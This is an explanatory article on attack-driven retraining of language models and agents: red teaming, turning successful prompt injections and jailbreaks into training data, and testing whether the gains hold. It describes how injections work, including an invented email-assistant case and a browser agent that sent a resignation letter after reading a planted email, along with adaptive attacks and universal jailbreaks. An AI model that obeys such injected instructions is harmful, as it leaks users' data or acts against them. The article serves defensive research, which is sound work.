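# Using attack results to build training data and retrain AI models for safety

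## How attack results become training data

In attack-driven retraining, developers make their AI model safer by attacking it, turning the successful attacks into training examples and retraining the model on them. Machine-learning researchers call the general method adversarial training, and it is older than chatbots. Developers now use it on large language models and on *agents*, language models that can also operate tools such as a mailbox or a web browser.

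Red teaming is the attacking half of this work. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) defines it as using people or AI to explore a new system's risks in a structured way. Programs can produce far more attacks than people can, but they often repeat tactics already known to work. OpenAI uses red-teaming results both to evaluate its models and to train them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the combination of attack and repair "purple-teaming", a term borrowed from cybersecurity.

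### One failure, from attack to retest

In an invented example, a user asks a commercial email assistant that runs on a language model to summarise the week's unread messages. One message looks like a delivery notice but contains an instruction for the assistant to forward the latest invoice to an outside address. The assistant forwards the invoice and writes the summary.

The *target model* is the model inside the assistant, and the developer attacks it and later retrains it. The attack is a *prompt injection*, which is text written to override the instructions a model should obey. It is indirect because the text sits in material that the model reads while doing its job. In a direct prompt injection, the user types the text into the conversation. In a *jailbreak*, the user words a request so as to get help that the developer trained the model to refuse.

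The correct response depends on the type of attack. He and colleagues point out that a model facing a jailbreak only needs to refuse, because the request itself is harmful. The email user made a harmless request, and the assistant has to read the message containing the attack to finish the summary. It has to ignore the line containing the attack and still use the rest of the message.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar failure in the browser agent of ChatGPT Atlas. An automated attacker planted an email that told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the resignation letter. OpenAI then used the attack to harden the system.

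To use the invoice failure, the developer needs a replayable record of what the user asked, what the attacker wanted, the injected text, and the steps the assistant took. A *judge*, which may be a person, a program or another model, then decides whether the attack succeeded. Here a few lines of code could check whether the invoice left the outbox. Harmful advice can't be checked this way, so developers commonly use a language model as the judge. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) criticise many such judges for counting any reply other than a refusal as a success for the attacker, even when its content is harmless. This error does more damage in a training pipeline than in a test report, because the developer then trains the model to avoid behaviour that was not wrong.

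Suppose the developer plants the hostile message in 200 test mailboxes and the assistant forwards the invoice in 60 of them. The *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of attacked tasks in which the attacker succeeds on a single attempt, is 30%. Other ways of counting are common. In one experiment, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) counts a task as broken if any of several attempts succeeds, which gives a higher figure for the same model. Two rates are comparable only if the attackers had the same number of tries.

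Next the developer has to settle what the assistant should have done. One procedure that He and colleagues describe needs no human writer. The developer runs the model on the same mailbox without the hostile line, checks that it completes the summary and saves its actions. Then the hostile line goes back in, and the developer trains the model to take the saved actions regardless. This is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the further training of a model to reproduce given responses. It lowers the loss

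$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid H'_k)\right]$$

where $a_k$ is the saved action at step $k$, $H'_k$ is everything the model has read by then, hostile line included, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to that action. The expectation runs over the recorded attacks.

*Reinforcement learning* (RL) doesn't need a saved answer. The model makes its own attempts at the attacked task, a scoring rule grades each one, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The same paper uses the score $r = U(1 - V)$, where $U$ is 1 if the user's task gets done and $V$ is 1 if the attacker's does. An assistant that writes the summary without sending the invoice scores 1. One that notices the attack and stops halfway through scores 0, the same as if it had sent the invoice.

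One example would teach the model little, so the developer makes variants with other senders, documents and phrasings. An injection's *technique* is the way it works, as distinct from its wording. One technique is to claim that the user's task is already finished, and another is to pass the instruction off as routine workflow data. He et al. argue that training on thousands of rewordings of one technique may fix a single weakness and leave the model open to other techniques. The set also needs *benign counterparts*, harmless requests that resemble the attack and that the model should fulfil. In this case, the user might ask the assistant to forward the latest invoice to an accountant at an outside address. If every training example that mentions forwarding an invoice is an attack, training can lower the loss by teaching the model never to forward invoices.

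After retraining, the developer attacks the assistant again and measures three things: the ASR, how often the assistant completes the user's task while under attack, and how often it does so in clean mailboxes. A low ASR means little without the other two figures because, as Rando and colleagues note, a model that refuses every request is safe but useless. Refusing some harmless requests is a milder form of this fault, called *over-refusal*.

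### The cycle as a sequence

One pass through these steps is a *round*, and for round $t$ it has this shape:

$$M_t \;\rightarrow\; A_t \;\rightarrow\; F_t \;\rightarrow\; D_t \;\rightarrow\; M_{t+1}$$

$M_t$ is the current target model. $A_t$ contains the records of all attacks on it, and $F_t$ contains the failures in $A_t$ confirmed by the judge and whoever checks the judge. $D_t$ is the training set that the developer builds from those failures. It includes the attacked tasks with their correct responses or scoring rules, the variants, and the harmless material added alongside them. $M_{t+1}$ is the model after training on $D_t$, and the next round begins with attacks on it.

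Each step can leave something out. The attack set $A_t$ contains only what the attackers thought of. The failure set $F_t$ omits any failure that the judge overlooks. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) considered such misses worse than false alarms, which a second check can catch. $F_t$ also excludes every attack that the model $M_t$ withstood. This focuses training on current weaknesses, but the set then contains nothing to maintain the model's existing resistance unless the developer adds some of those attacks back.

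Teams differ in how often they repeat the cycle of attack and training. In their main experiments, He and colleagues attack a fixed model, collect the successful attacks and train once. OpenAI describes a continuing process for Atlas: it trains new versions of the agent against its best automated attacker, prioritizes the attacks that currently succeed, and ships the result to users. It does not expect to finish, because it considers prompt injection, like online fraud, unlikely ever to be fully solved.

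### Origins in image classification

The method comes from research on programs that classify images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) described a way to fool such a program that takes little computation. Each pixel is shifted up or down by a small fixed amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction increases the program's error. A network that misclassified about 1% of ordinary handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered ones.

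They then trained a network to classify both ordinary and altered digits correctly. Each kind contributed half of the training loss, and the altered digits were recomputed throughout training to target the network's current state. Error on altered digits fell to 17.9%, and error on ordinary digits also fell slightly. Szegedy and other colleagues had tried a similar mixture earlier, but their attacks took too much computation for extensive experiments.

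In a control experiment from the 2014 paper, networks trained on digits with random noise of the same size as the attack's changes still misread 86% to 90% of attacked digits. The gain therefore came from searching for the particular changes that made the network fail, since extra variety in the training images did almost nothing.

Three years later Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the idea its standard formula:

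$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $\mathcal{D}$ the source of the images, $\theta$ the weights of the network and $L$ the loss, a measure of how wrong the network is. $S$ is the set of permitted changes, such as all those that alter no pixel by more than $\epsilon$. The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted change $\delta$ that increases the loss most for a given image. The outer part is the developer's problem of choosing weights that keep the average of those worst losses small. If the loss is small for every change in $S$, no permitted attack can fool the network.

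Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the outcome of training depends on how thoroughly the attack searches for it. Mądry and colleagues compared Goodfellow's single-step attack with one that takes many small steps. When the permitted changes were large, networks trained against the single-step attack overfitted to it. They classified images from that attack well but had no resistance to the many-step attack.

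Training against the stronger attack worked better, but the protection was limited. The resulting network correctly classified 98.8% of unaltered handwritten digits and 89.3% under the hardest test. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% under the hardest test. For the digits, accuracy dropped sharply soon after the changes to the images exceeded the size used in training.

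### Why the formula does not carry over to language

By 2022 developers were searching language models for failures in a similar way. Perez and colleagues automated the search: one language model wrote test questions, the target model answered, and a classifier picked out the offensive answers. Half a million questions produced 18,444 offensive replies from a DeepMind chatbot. A question-writing model they trained with RL did far better, drawing offensive replies over 40% of the time, but it relied on one successful theme, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". In the same year Anthropic released 38,961 attacks along with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), which describes its early efforts to discover, measure and reduce harmful outputs.

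The set $S$ of permitted changes did not carry over from image research. A numerical bound makes sense for images because the right answer depends on the input. If an attacker replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, the label "dog" is correct, so a change has to be small to count as an attack. Rando and colleagues observe that this reasoning does not apply to jailbreaks. The developer wants no harmful output whatever the user types, so every possible input is a permitted attack. Role-play, a false claim of authority, a very long prompt and a string of gibberish all qualify, and no measure of distance puts them all within one bound.

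Without $S$, the inner maximum is not well defined. Text is also hard to search because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by tiny amounts in the direction that raises the error. In 2025 Rando and colleagues wrote that people were still better than programs at finding the worst inputs. That is now doubtful, because OpenAI's GPT-Red, a model trained to attack other models, found more successful injections than human attackers did in one set of scenarios. But better search does not define $S$, and neither people nor programs can show that they have found the worst case.

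In practice, developers of language models replace the maximum over all permitted changes with an average over the attacks they found, which make up $D_t$. A small average loss shows that the model handles the attacks in $D_t$, but does not by itself show that it would handle others. Even for images, where the permitted changes are bounded, Rando and colleagues regard the problem as largely unsolved.

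### A general distinction, or recognition of the attacks shown

Suppose the email assistant's ASR falls from 30% to 2% when the developer replays the attacks from training. The model may have learnt a general distinction between its user's requests and text that arrives in a message. Or it may have learnt to disregard text with certain phrases or in a certain place, because the attacks in $D_t$ shared those features. Either would produce the 2%, and if both separate the training examples equally well, training does not push the model towards the first. The central question about the method is whether retraining teaches the general distinction or only recognition of the attacks shown. Wallace and colleagues say that models quickly overfit to small collections of attacks.

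*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that models learn to recognize attacks by surface features. The study put two harmless exam questions into one prompt and gave it to models before and after training against prompt injection. Llama 3, an open model from Meta, refused the second question 4% of the time before this training and 90% of the time after training with a method called StruQ. The trained model refused the first question only 6% of the time. The second question was also harmless, but it came after the first task, where injections tend to appear.

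The same paper reports a weaker effect for single words that are common in attacks. Its headline figure, an increase of up to 50 percentage points in false refusals, comes from separate filter programs, not retrained models. Retraining raised false refusals by at most about 12 points, and one model refused slightly less often than before.

These results concern defences with rather narrow training data. He and colleagues note that StruQ and SecAlign, the other method that Li and colleagues tested, use injections that come from templates or are designed by hand. The results therefore don't show what a model would learn from a broader collection of attacks, but they do show that a model can resist known attacks at a high rate while following a crude rule. To find out what a model has learnt, a developer has to test it with attacks kept out of training, and how informative the test is depends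 on how much those attacks differ from the ones in $D_t$.

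## How to test whether a gain extends beyond the attacks used

A *held-out attack* is one that the developer uses for testing but not for training. It can differ from the training attacks in its wording, its technique, the task it disrupts or the attacker behind it. These differences give a rough six-level scale of difficulty, from replayed training attacks to human attackers who choose their own methods. The order isn't strict, because an unfamiliar technique is sometimes harder to resist than an unfamiliar task.

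### Six levels of test

The developer can start by replaying the training attacks. If the email assistant still forwards the invoice, training has failed even on the attacks it used. If it doesn't, the model has fitted its training data, perhaps by memorising it. The measured improvement can also be misleading. The developer kept only attacks that succeeded, so the old model's recorded ASR on them is 100%. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an attack that works one time in five can enter the training set after a single lucky attempt. If every attack in the set were like this, the old model's ASR would fall to about 20% on a replay, without any retraining. A fair comparison therefore requires new runs of both models on the same attacks.

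If a model resists new attacks from the same generator, with different senders, documents and phrasing, it has not just memorised particular texts. But it may still be following a crude rule, because generators produce repetitive attacks. The generator that Perez and colleagues trained often used the word "invisible", so a chatbot that had learnt to be careful around that word would have done well on further questions from it.

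To test whether a gain extends to a new attack technique, the developer leaves that technique out of training entirely. For example, the assistant might be trained on messages that claim the user's task is finished, then tested on messages that present the attacker's instruction as workflow data. A low ASR on the second kind is the first real evidence that the model distinguishes its user's requests from text in a message, but other explanations are possible. If both techniques put the instruction at the end of the message, the model could pass by ignoring the ends of messages, which is the kind of positional rule that Li and colleagues found.

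A model can be tested against the same attack techniques in new tasks and domains. An assistant trained on mailboxes, for example, might face them in a calendar, a web browser or a code repository. In a study by He and colleagues, agents trained on one collection of simulated tasks, AgentDyn, were tested on another, AgentDojo, which shares no user tasks with it. Results can differ greatly between settings. Citing Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reported that a prompt injection attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a system that operates a graphical interface, with extended thinking on and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Good results across several settings show that the resistance isn't tied to one kind of task. But the attacks are still fixed in advance, and a model that recognises an artificial test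 may behave better in it than in real use.

An *adaptive attack* is one that the attacker revises in response to how the tested model behaves. Researchers also use the term for an attack by someone who knows how the defence works, whether or not that attacker keeps revising, as He and colleagues point out. In their own tests, a program plants an injection, observes what the agent does, rewrites the text and tries again, up to about 250 times per task. Such searches take too much computation to supply thousands of training attacks, but a test needs far fewer. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that adaptive attackers defeated 12 published defences, most of which had looked almost unbreakable in their original tests. A model that passes a test at this level has withstood one search with a set number of attempts, and a more thorough search may still succeed,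 as Mądry and colleagues found with their image networks.

The last level of testing uses independent human attackers, who work outside the team that built the training set, choose their own techniques and don't know which ones the developer covered. They are useful even if they are no stronger than attack programs, because their attacks differ from those of the generator that supplied the training data. Anthropic combined this level with new settings when it had professional red-teamers attack Claude Opus 4.8 in 129 web environments held out from training, VentureBeat reported. If such attackers fail, the developer learns only that those people could not succeed in the time they had. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found *universal jailbreaks*, techniques that override safeguards across a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

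### How the mix of attacks changes the result

Suppose that techniques A and B each succeed on 60% of tasks, and that the developer's training set consists almost entirely of A. After retraining, A succeeds on 5% of tasks and B on 58%. The overall ASR is a weighted average,

$$\text{ASR} = w_A \times 5\% + w_B \times 58\%$$

where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the shares of the two techniques in the test set.

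| Test set | ASR before retraining | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 60% | 5% |
| B only | 60% | 58% |
| 90% A, 10% B | 60% | 10.3% |
| 50% A, 50% B | 60% | 31.5% |

For the same model, the developer would report an improvement of almost 50 percentage points with the 90% set and 28.5 points with the even set. If the test attacks come from the generator that wrote the training attacks, the test set will probably look like the 90% set, because that generator tends to produce A.

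Neither average predicts how often a determined attacker would succeed. Someone who notices that A has stopped working will switch to B and succeed on 58% of tasks. Developers therefore need the ASR for each technique, and the highest is often the most useful. He and colleagues, for example, compare retrained agents by their worst rate across three unseen attacks.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on the attackers' goals, resources and information, and on what counts as success. Two rates can support a claim that one model is safer than another only if these conditions match. In the example, the 60% comes from an even test set and the 10.3% from a set dominated by A, so the developer who compares them has changed the attackers as well as the model.

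B's drop from 60% to 58% is no evidence of improvement, because with 100 test tasks the standard error of a rate near 60% is about 5 points. On a test of 40 tasks, the size that He and colleagues used to compare attack generators, one task shifts the rate by 2.5 points.

### Control conditions

A fall in attack success rate (ASR) on held-out attacks shows that the new model is more resistant than the old one, but not that the attack data caused the change. Retraining also adds more refusals and more training steps, and either could lower the rate by itself.

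The most direct control is a second copy of the old model, trained on an equal amount of ordinary safety data. For jailbreaks, this data could be plain harmful requests paired with refusals, without role-play or other disguise. If this copy resists held-out jailbreaks as well as the model trained on attacks does, the developer gained nothing from collecting the attacks.

*AttentionSwitch* (2026) includes a comparison similar to this one, for a jailbreak defence that learns which attention heads (small components inside a language model) to strengthen or weaken. The defended model rejected 96.58% of attacks on average when trained on a mix of plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks and computer-optimised jailbreaks, 96.44% when trained on plain harmful requests alone, and 98.32% when trained on human-written jailbreaks alone. Without the plain-request result, a reader could easily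 have credited the jailbreaks in the mixed training data with nearly all of the model's resistance. The figures may not carry over to ordinary retraining, which works differently from this defence.

The control copy should also be trained on the same number of examples for the same number of steps. Otherwise, the comparison can't separate the effect of the kind of data from the effect of its quantity. Goodfellow and colleagues used a random-noise control for this purpose in image networks. For language models, the number of examples should include any extra harmless ones, since these can also change behaviour.

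Testing a model on benign requests can show whether it has become safer by doing less. In one of He and colleagues' experiments, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B completed 40% of attack-free tasks before retraining and 15% after supervised fine-tuning on attacks from one generator. An agent that completes so few tasks has fewer opportunities to carry out an injected instruction, so its attack success rate may fall even if it is little better at recognising attacks.

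The choice of benign requests also affects the result. After training on all three kinds of harmful example, the defence in *AttentionSwitch* passed 97.68% of benign requests but had an over-refusal rate of 10.08%. Both figures can be right only if they come from different sets of requests. Over-refusal tests usually contain harmless requests that sound harmful, which reveal mistakes that everyday questions about cooking or spelling would not. For the same reason, the email assistant's test set should include legitimate requests to forward invoices.

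Developers can also undermine a held-out test by splitting the data too late. If a developer writes 50 variants of each technique and then divides all the variants at random, every technique will appear in both training and testing. The test then measures only whether the gain extends to new wordings of techniques used in training. To test on new techniques, the developer has to assign each technique to either training or testing before writing its variants.

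Reserving a technique for testing is harder when one attack can combine several techniques. *AutoPI* (2026), which generates injections from a catalogue of techniques, labelled the techniques in successful injections from several attack programs on the IPI Arena benchmark. Injections from one program, PIMiner, had an average of 5.2 technique labels each, compared with 1.6 for AutoPI's own. Every attack that contains the reserved technique has to be removed from the training set, including those that combine it with other techniques.

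A program that generates attacks from a catalogue of techniques will appear to cover that catalogue, so *AutoPI* adds a second measure that doesn't use it. It replaces each attack's goal, names, addresses and account numbers with placeholders, converts the remaining text into a numerical vector and measures how varied the vectors are. Two attacks that differ only in the account number they target then look alike. A developer could use the same procedure to look for near-copies of training attacks in a test set.

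Finally, the test should use a different judge from the one that scored the model during training. RL rewards whatever the judge scores highly, including answers it scores wrongly, and the same judge would repeat those mistakes in the test. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) similarly recommend separating the final judge from the judge that guides the attack where possible, and they disclose that a single model filled both roles in part of their study.

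A separate judge can still favour one model over another. Let $\alpha$ be the true attack success rate, $T$ the share of real successes that the judge catches, and $F$ the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

$$T\alpha + F(1-\alpha)$$

In one example, attacks truly succeed half the time against two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's responses. But the judge overcounts successes on one system and undercounts them on the other, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%. Retraining can create the same problem if it gives the model a new style of refusal. Developers should therefore check the judge against human decisions separately for the old model's responses and the new model's.

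### Repeated attempts

An attacker rarely has to stop after one failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, it fails with probability $1-p$, and $k$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt has a $p$ = 1% chance of success and the attacker makes $k$ = 100 independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. The attacker therefore succeeds at least once about 63% of the time.

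A model that refuses a request once may comply if the user asks again. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, without a jailbreak. With one response per request, their language-model judge counted no successes. With 100 responses per request, it counted at least one success for 50% of the requests, though an informal manual review put the figure at about 42%. An attack that uses 100 attempts should therefore be compared with the plain request repeated 100 times.

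The judge's errors build up in the same way. If a judge wrongly flags each harmless response with an independent 1% probability, it has a 63% chance of reporting at least one false success over 100 harmless responses. In the experiment with Llama 2, a crude judge that only looked for refusal phrases reported success on all 50 requests.

Real attempts are not independent, because some tasks are much easier to attack than others, and an attack that fails on a difficult task will probably fail there again. Across a varied set of tasks, the success rate therefore rises more slowly with repeated attempts than the formula predicts from the average $p$. For example, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks by the security firm Gray Swan on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. From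 the single-attempt figure, the formula predicts about 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100.

An attacker who learns from each failure may make later attempts more likely to succeed. $p$ then rises during the attack, so a calculation based on the first attempt can underestimate the risk.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model the differences between requests directly. They give each harmful request its own success probability and assume that these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large $k$, the share of requests that survive all the attempts is then roughly

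$$C\,k^{-\alpha}$$

Here $C$ is a constant and $\alpha$ is a parameter of the beta distribution, unrelated to the success rate above. This share shrinks much more slowly than $(1-p)^k$. Using 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the ASR at 1,000 attempts with an average error of under 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. Their model covers repeated random sampling but not attackers who learn.

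Such differences can reverse a comparison. If an attack always succeeds on ten of 100 tasks and never on the other 90, the ASR is 10% however many times the attacker tries. If retraining then leaves every task with an independent 1% chance that each attempt succeeds, the ASR falls from 10% to 1% on a single attempt but rises from 10% to 63% over 100 attempts. Feng and colleagues observed this kind of reversal between two jailbreak methods used against GPT-4.1-mini. One had a lower ASR on a single attempt but had overtaken the other by the fifteenth.

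Results at several attempt budgets show whether a gain holds when attackers get more tries. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives results for two budgets on one benchmark. With a single attempt, the attack success rate was 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Opus 5. With up to 15 attempts, the rates were 5.5% and 2.0%.

The denominator of an attack success rate matters as much as the number of attempts. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each web environment and reported that 1.4% of individual attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. The share of environments in which at least one attack succeeded could be much higher.

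### Attacker effort

Another measure is how much work it takes to find a failure. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, an attacker needs $1/p$ attempts on average, so halving $p$ doubles the average number of attempts. With human attackers, researchers usually measure the time it takes to find a failure.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used this measure in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, an early study of attack-driven retraining at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. One language model wrote the next sentence of a short story, and another model, the classifier, had to block any sentence that introduced an injury to a character. The team attacked and retrained the classifier. An attack succeeded if it contained an injury that the classifier accepted as safe.

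The attacks came in three rounds. Contractors first wrote them by hand. The team then had the language model GPT-3 paraphrase these attacks and kept the versions that still fooled the classifier. In the last round, contractors worked with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. After each round, the team trained a new classifier on all the data so far. The training set stayed at 166,210 labelled passages because the team removed one ordinary passage for each attack it added.

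Contractors then used the tool to attack the different versions of the classifier. Each working day, the team assigned them a version at random without telling them which. A smaller experiment compared the first and last versions with and without the tool. With it, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the first version and 26 minutes in the last. Without it, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44, a factor of 2.2 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.5).

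An ordinary accuracy test would not have detected the improvement. Of 100,033 new random passages, 2,447 contained injuries, and every version of the classifier missed two or three of these. That was too few failures to distinguish the classifiers, but people who deliberately searched for failures could tell them apart.

Contractors tested the final classifier with the same kinds of attack used to build its training data, so the doubling shows resistance only to new examples of familiar attacks. Better tools also offset much of the gain. Breaking the final classifier with the tool took 26 minutes, only six more than breaking the original without it. The attackers' skill also affected the outcome. Contractors tended to submit borderline cases against the stronger classifiers, while the researchers used the same tool with different strategies and found missed injuries that were more obvious.

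AISI now compares commercial systems by how long experts take to break their safeguards. It reported that finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took 40 times as long on one model as on another released six months earlier. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours.

The time needed to jailbreak a model for one kind of request may not apply to another. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimates that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow category of biological misuse requests and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Jailbreak times for recent models from different providers ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. The speaker attributes the progress to investment in safeguards,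 which can include separate programs that flag harmful conversations as well as additional training. The 40-fold increase between two whole systems therefore can't be credited to retraining alone, because the comparison has no control that isolates the training data.

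## Collecting failures and checking that they are real

Developers can collect failures from human attackers, language models prompted to attack, generators trained to attack, and attacks on products already in use. The source affects how much each failure costs to collect, how much the attacks vary, and how closely they resemble real attacks.

### Where failures come from

Human attackers have a wide range of ideas. Inie and colleagues, cited in *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injections, sorted the approaches of people who attack language models into 12 strategies and 35 techniques. But people are expensive. In *Beat the AI* (2020), Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues had crowdworkers write 36,000 questions that reading-comprehension programs answered wrongly, at a total cost of about $27,000, or 75 cents a question. Workers beat the weakest of three programs on 59.4% of attempts and the strongest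 on 44.0%, so finding each failure took more attempts against a stronger program. Jailbreaking a current chatbot takes more skill and far more time than writing these questions, as AISI's tests showed.

Two prompted language models can search for injections that succeed. One rewrites an injection after reading what the target did, and the other scores how close the target came to carrying it out. He et al. test their agents with two such searches. One explores a tree of rewrites and drops the low-scoring branches, while the other keeps a varied grid of candidates and evolves it over many generations. Both use too much compute per task to generate a full training set. Some searches limit the rewriting model to a fixed list of rules, but letting it rewrite freely often works better.

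A trained generator spreads the cost of searching over many tasks. RL-Hammer and PISmith, the two generators that He and colleagues examine, learn by reinforcement learning. For each goal, the generator writes a group of candidate injections, and each candidate gets a reward $r$ of 1 if the target carries out the injected task and 0 if it doesn't. The training method then computes

$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

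where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose two of eight candidates succeed. Then $\mu$ is 0.25 and $\sigma$ about 0.43, so each success has an $A$ of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes candidates with a positive $A$ more likely and the others less likely. A success earns the same reward whether its technique is new or the generator has already used it a thousand times, which can lead to *mode collapse*, the repeated use of a few techniques.

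The generator can start as a copy of the target, so the developer doesn't need a stronger model. A team collecting training data keeps every successful injection, including those the generator wrote during its own training, which a team would discard if it only wanted to measure the strength of the finished generator's attacks. These early injections probably add variety, because the generator wrote them before it began to rely on a few techniques.

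Attacks on products in use are the most realistic, because real people made them for their own purposes. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) mentions an early case, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which its developers shut down after users attacked it. But these failures are hard to turn into complete records. In a simulated environment, the developer knows which text is hostile, where it is and what it is for. With a deployed agent, the developer has to reconstruct this information from logs, which may contain private messages or refer to web pages that have since changed. The developer also sees only the attacks that someone noticed.

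### Early comparisons with ordinary data

Attacks are worth collecting only if they make better training examples than ordinary data. Between 2019 and 2021, three studies compared the two directly and came to different conclusions.

Dinan and colleagues trained a classifier to flag offensive messages, starting with comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowdworkers then tried to write messages that they considered offensive but that the classifier would accept. The team collected 1,000 such messages in each of three rounds, and after each round trained a new classifier on all the messages collected so far. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the latest one. For comparison, the team collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who had no classifier to beat. In both datasets, the team added nine harmless messages for every offensive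 one.

The table reports F1 scores for offensive messages. F1 is the harmonic mean of *recall* (the share of offensive messages that the classifier catches) and *precision* (the share of its flags that are correct).

| Test set | Original classifier | Trained on ordinary messages | Trained on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3% | 82.1% | 78.0% |
| Ordinary messages | 68.1% | 88.0% | 83.7% |
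| Attacks, all three rounds | 0% | 41.8% | 67.6% |

The original classifier scores 0 on the attacks because the set contains only offensive messages that it had accepted. Training on attacks gave by far the best result on attacks. On the Wikipedia comments, the new classifier had higher recall than the original (86% versus 82%) but lower precision (71% versus 85%). It flagged more harmless comments, which is the equivalent of over-refusal in a chatbot.

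Workers also found the later classifiers harder to beat. The workers' average score fell from 4.56 points out of 5 in the first round to 1.6 in the third. But the test attacks came from the same collection as the training attacks, so the 67.6% measures resistance only to new attacks of the same kind. The team then let workers reply within a conversation, where a message could be offensive because of what came before it. The average score rose to 2.89, even though the classifier had already trained on all three rounds.

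Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) ran a larger study, *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, in which 741 crowdworkers read short Wikipedia passages and wrote five questions about each. The team randomly assigned each worker to one of three groups. The first tried to fool BERT, a language model of the time, the second tried to fool another model, ELECTRA, and the third had no model to fool. All workers earned a base pay of 75 cents for five questions, and the first two groups earned a bonus of 15 cents for each question their model got wrong. The project took seven months and cost about $50,000, but it covered only one round.

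The team used this material to build training sets of equal size on the same passages. For BERT, there were three sets of about 11,300 questions each. The first contained the questions that had fooled BERT. The second was a random selection of questions from the same group of workers, whether or not the questions had fooled BERT. The third came from the workers who had no model.

The team first tested models on questions that Bartolo and colleagues had collected adversarially. After training on the questions that fooled BERT, a third model, RoBERTa, gave exactly the right answer to 21.9% of the hardest set, compared with 12.8% after training on ordinary questions. The team then tested models on 12 datasets from other sources, most of them not built to fool a model. BERT did significantly better on nine of the 12 after training on ordinary questions, by more than 10 percentage points on six.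 On a set of biomedical questions, for example, its accuracy was 35.1% after ordinary training and 23.5% after training on the questions that had fooled it.

The random selection from the adversarial group usually did better than the questions that had fooled the model. On the biomedical set it gave 30.3%. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model explains their results better than succeeding does. Developers who retrain models on attacks usually keep only the ones that worked, but this result suggests that the failed ones may be useful too.

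The bonus also affected what workers wrote. Those offered it asked fewer questions about dates and people than the ordinary group did, perhaps because they had noticed that the models answered those well. In samples of 100 questions, seven from the ordinary group needed numerical reasoning, compared with 11 of the bonus group's questions that fooled BERT and 18 of the bonus group's questions chosen at random.

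Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, tested whether more rounds would give a better result. Models had to decide whether a statement follows from a paragraph. The team used only ten paragraphs, so that models could improve quickly, and ran 20 rounds under three conditions: workers had no model to fool, a fixed model to fool, or a model that the team retrained after every round. Each condition produced 550 statements per round. For the test set, researchers wrote about 1,000 statements on the same paragraphs without using a model.

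Training on ordinary data gave the highest accuracy after the first four rounds, but adding more of it soon stopped helping much. After 20 rounds, the model trained on updated-model data was the most accurate, making 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. The model trained on fixed-model data came second. The differences between all three were statistically significant. The best model reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for humans. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one.

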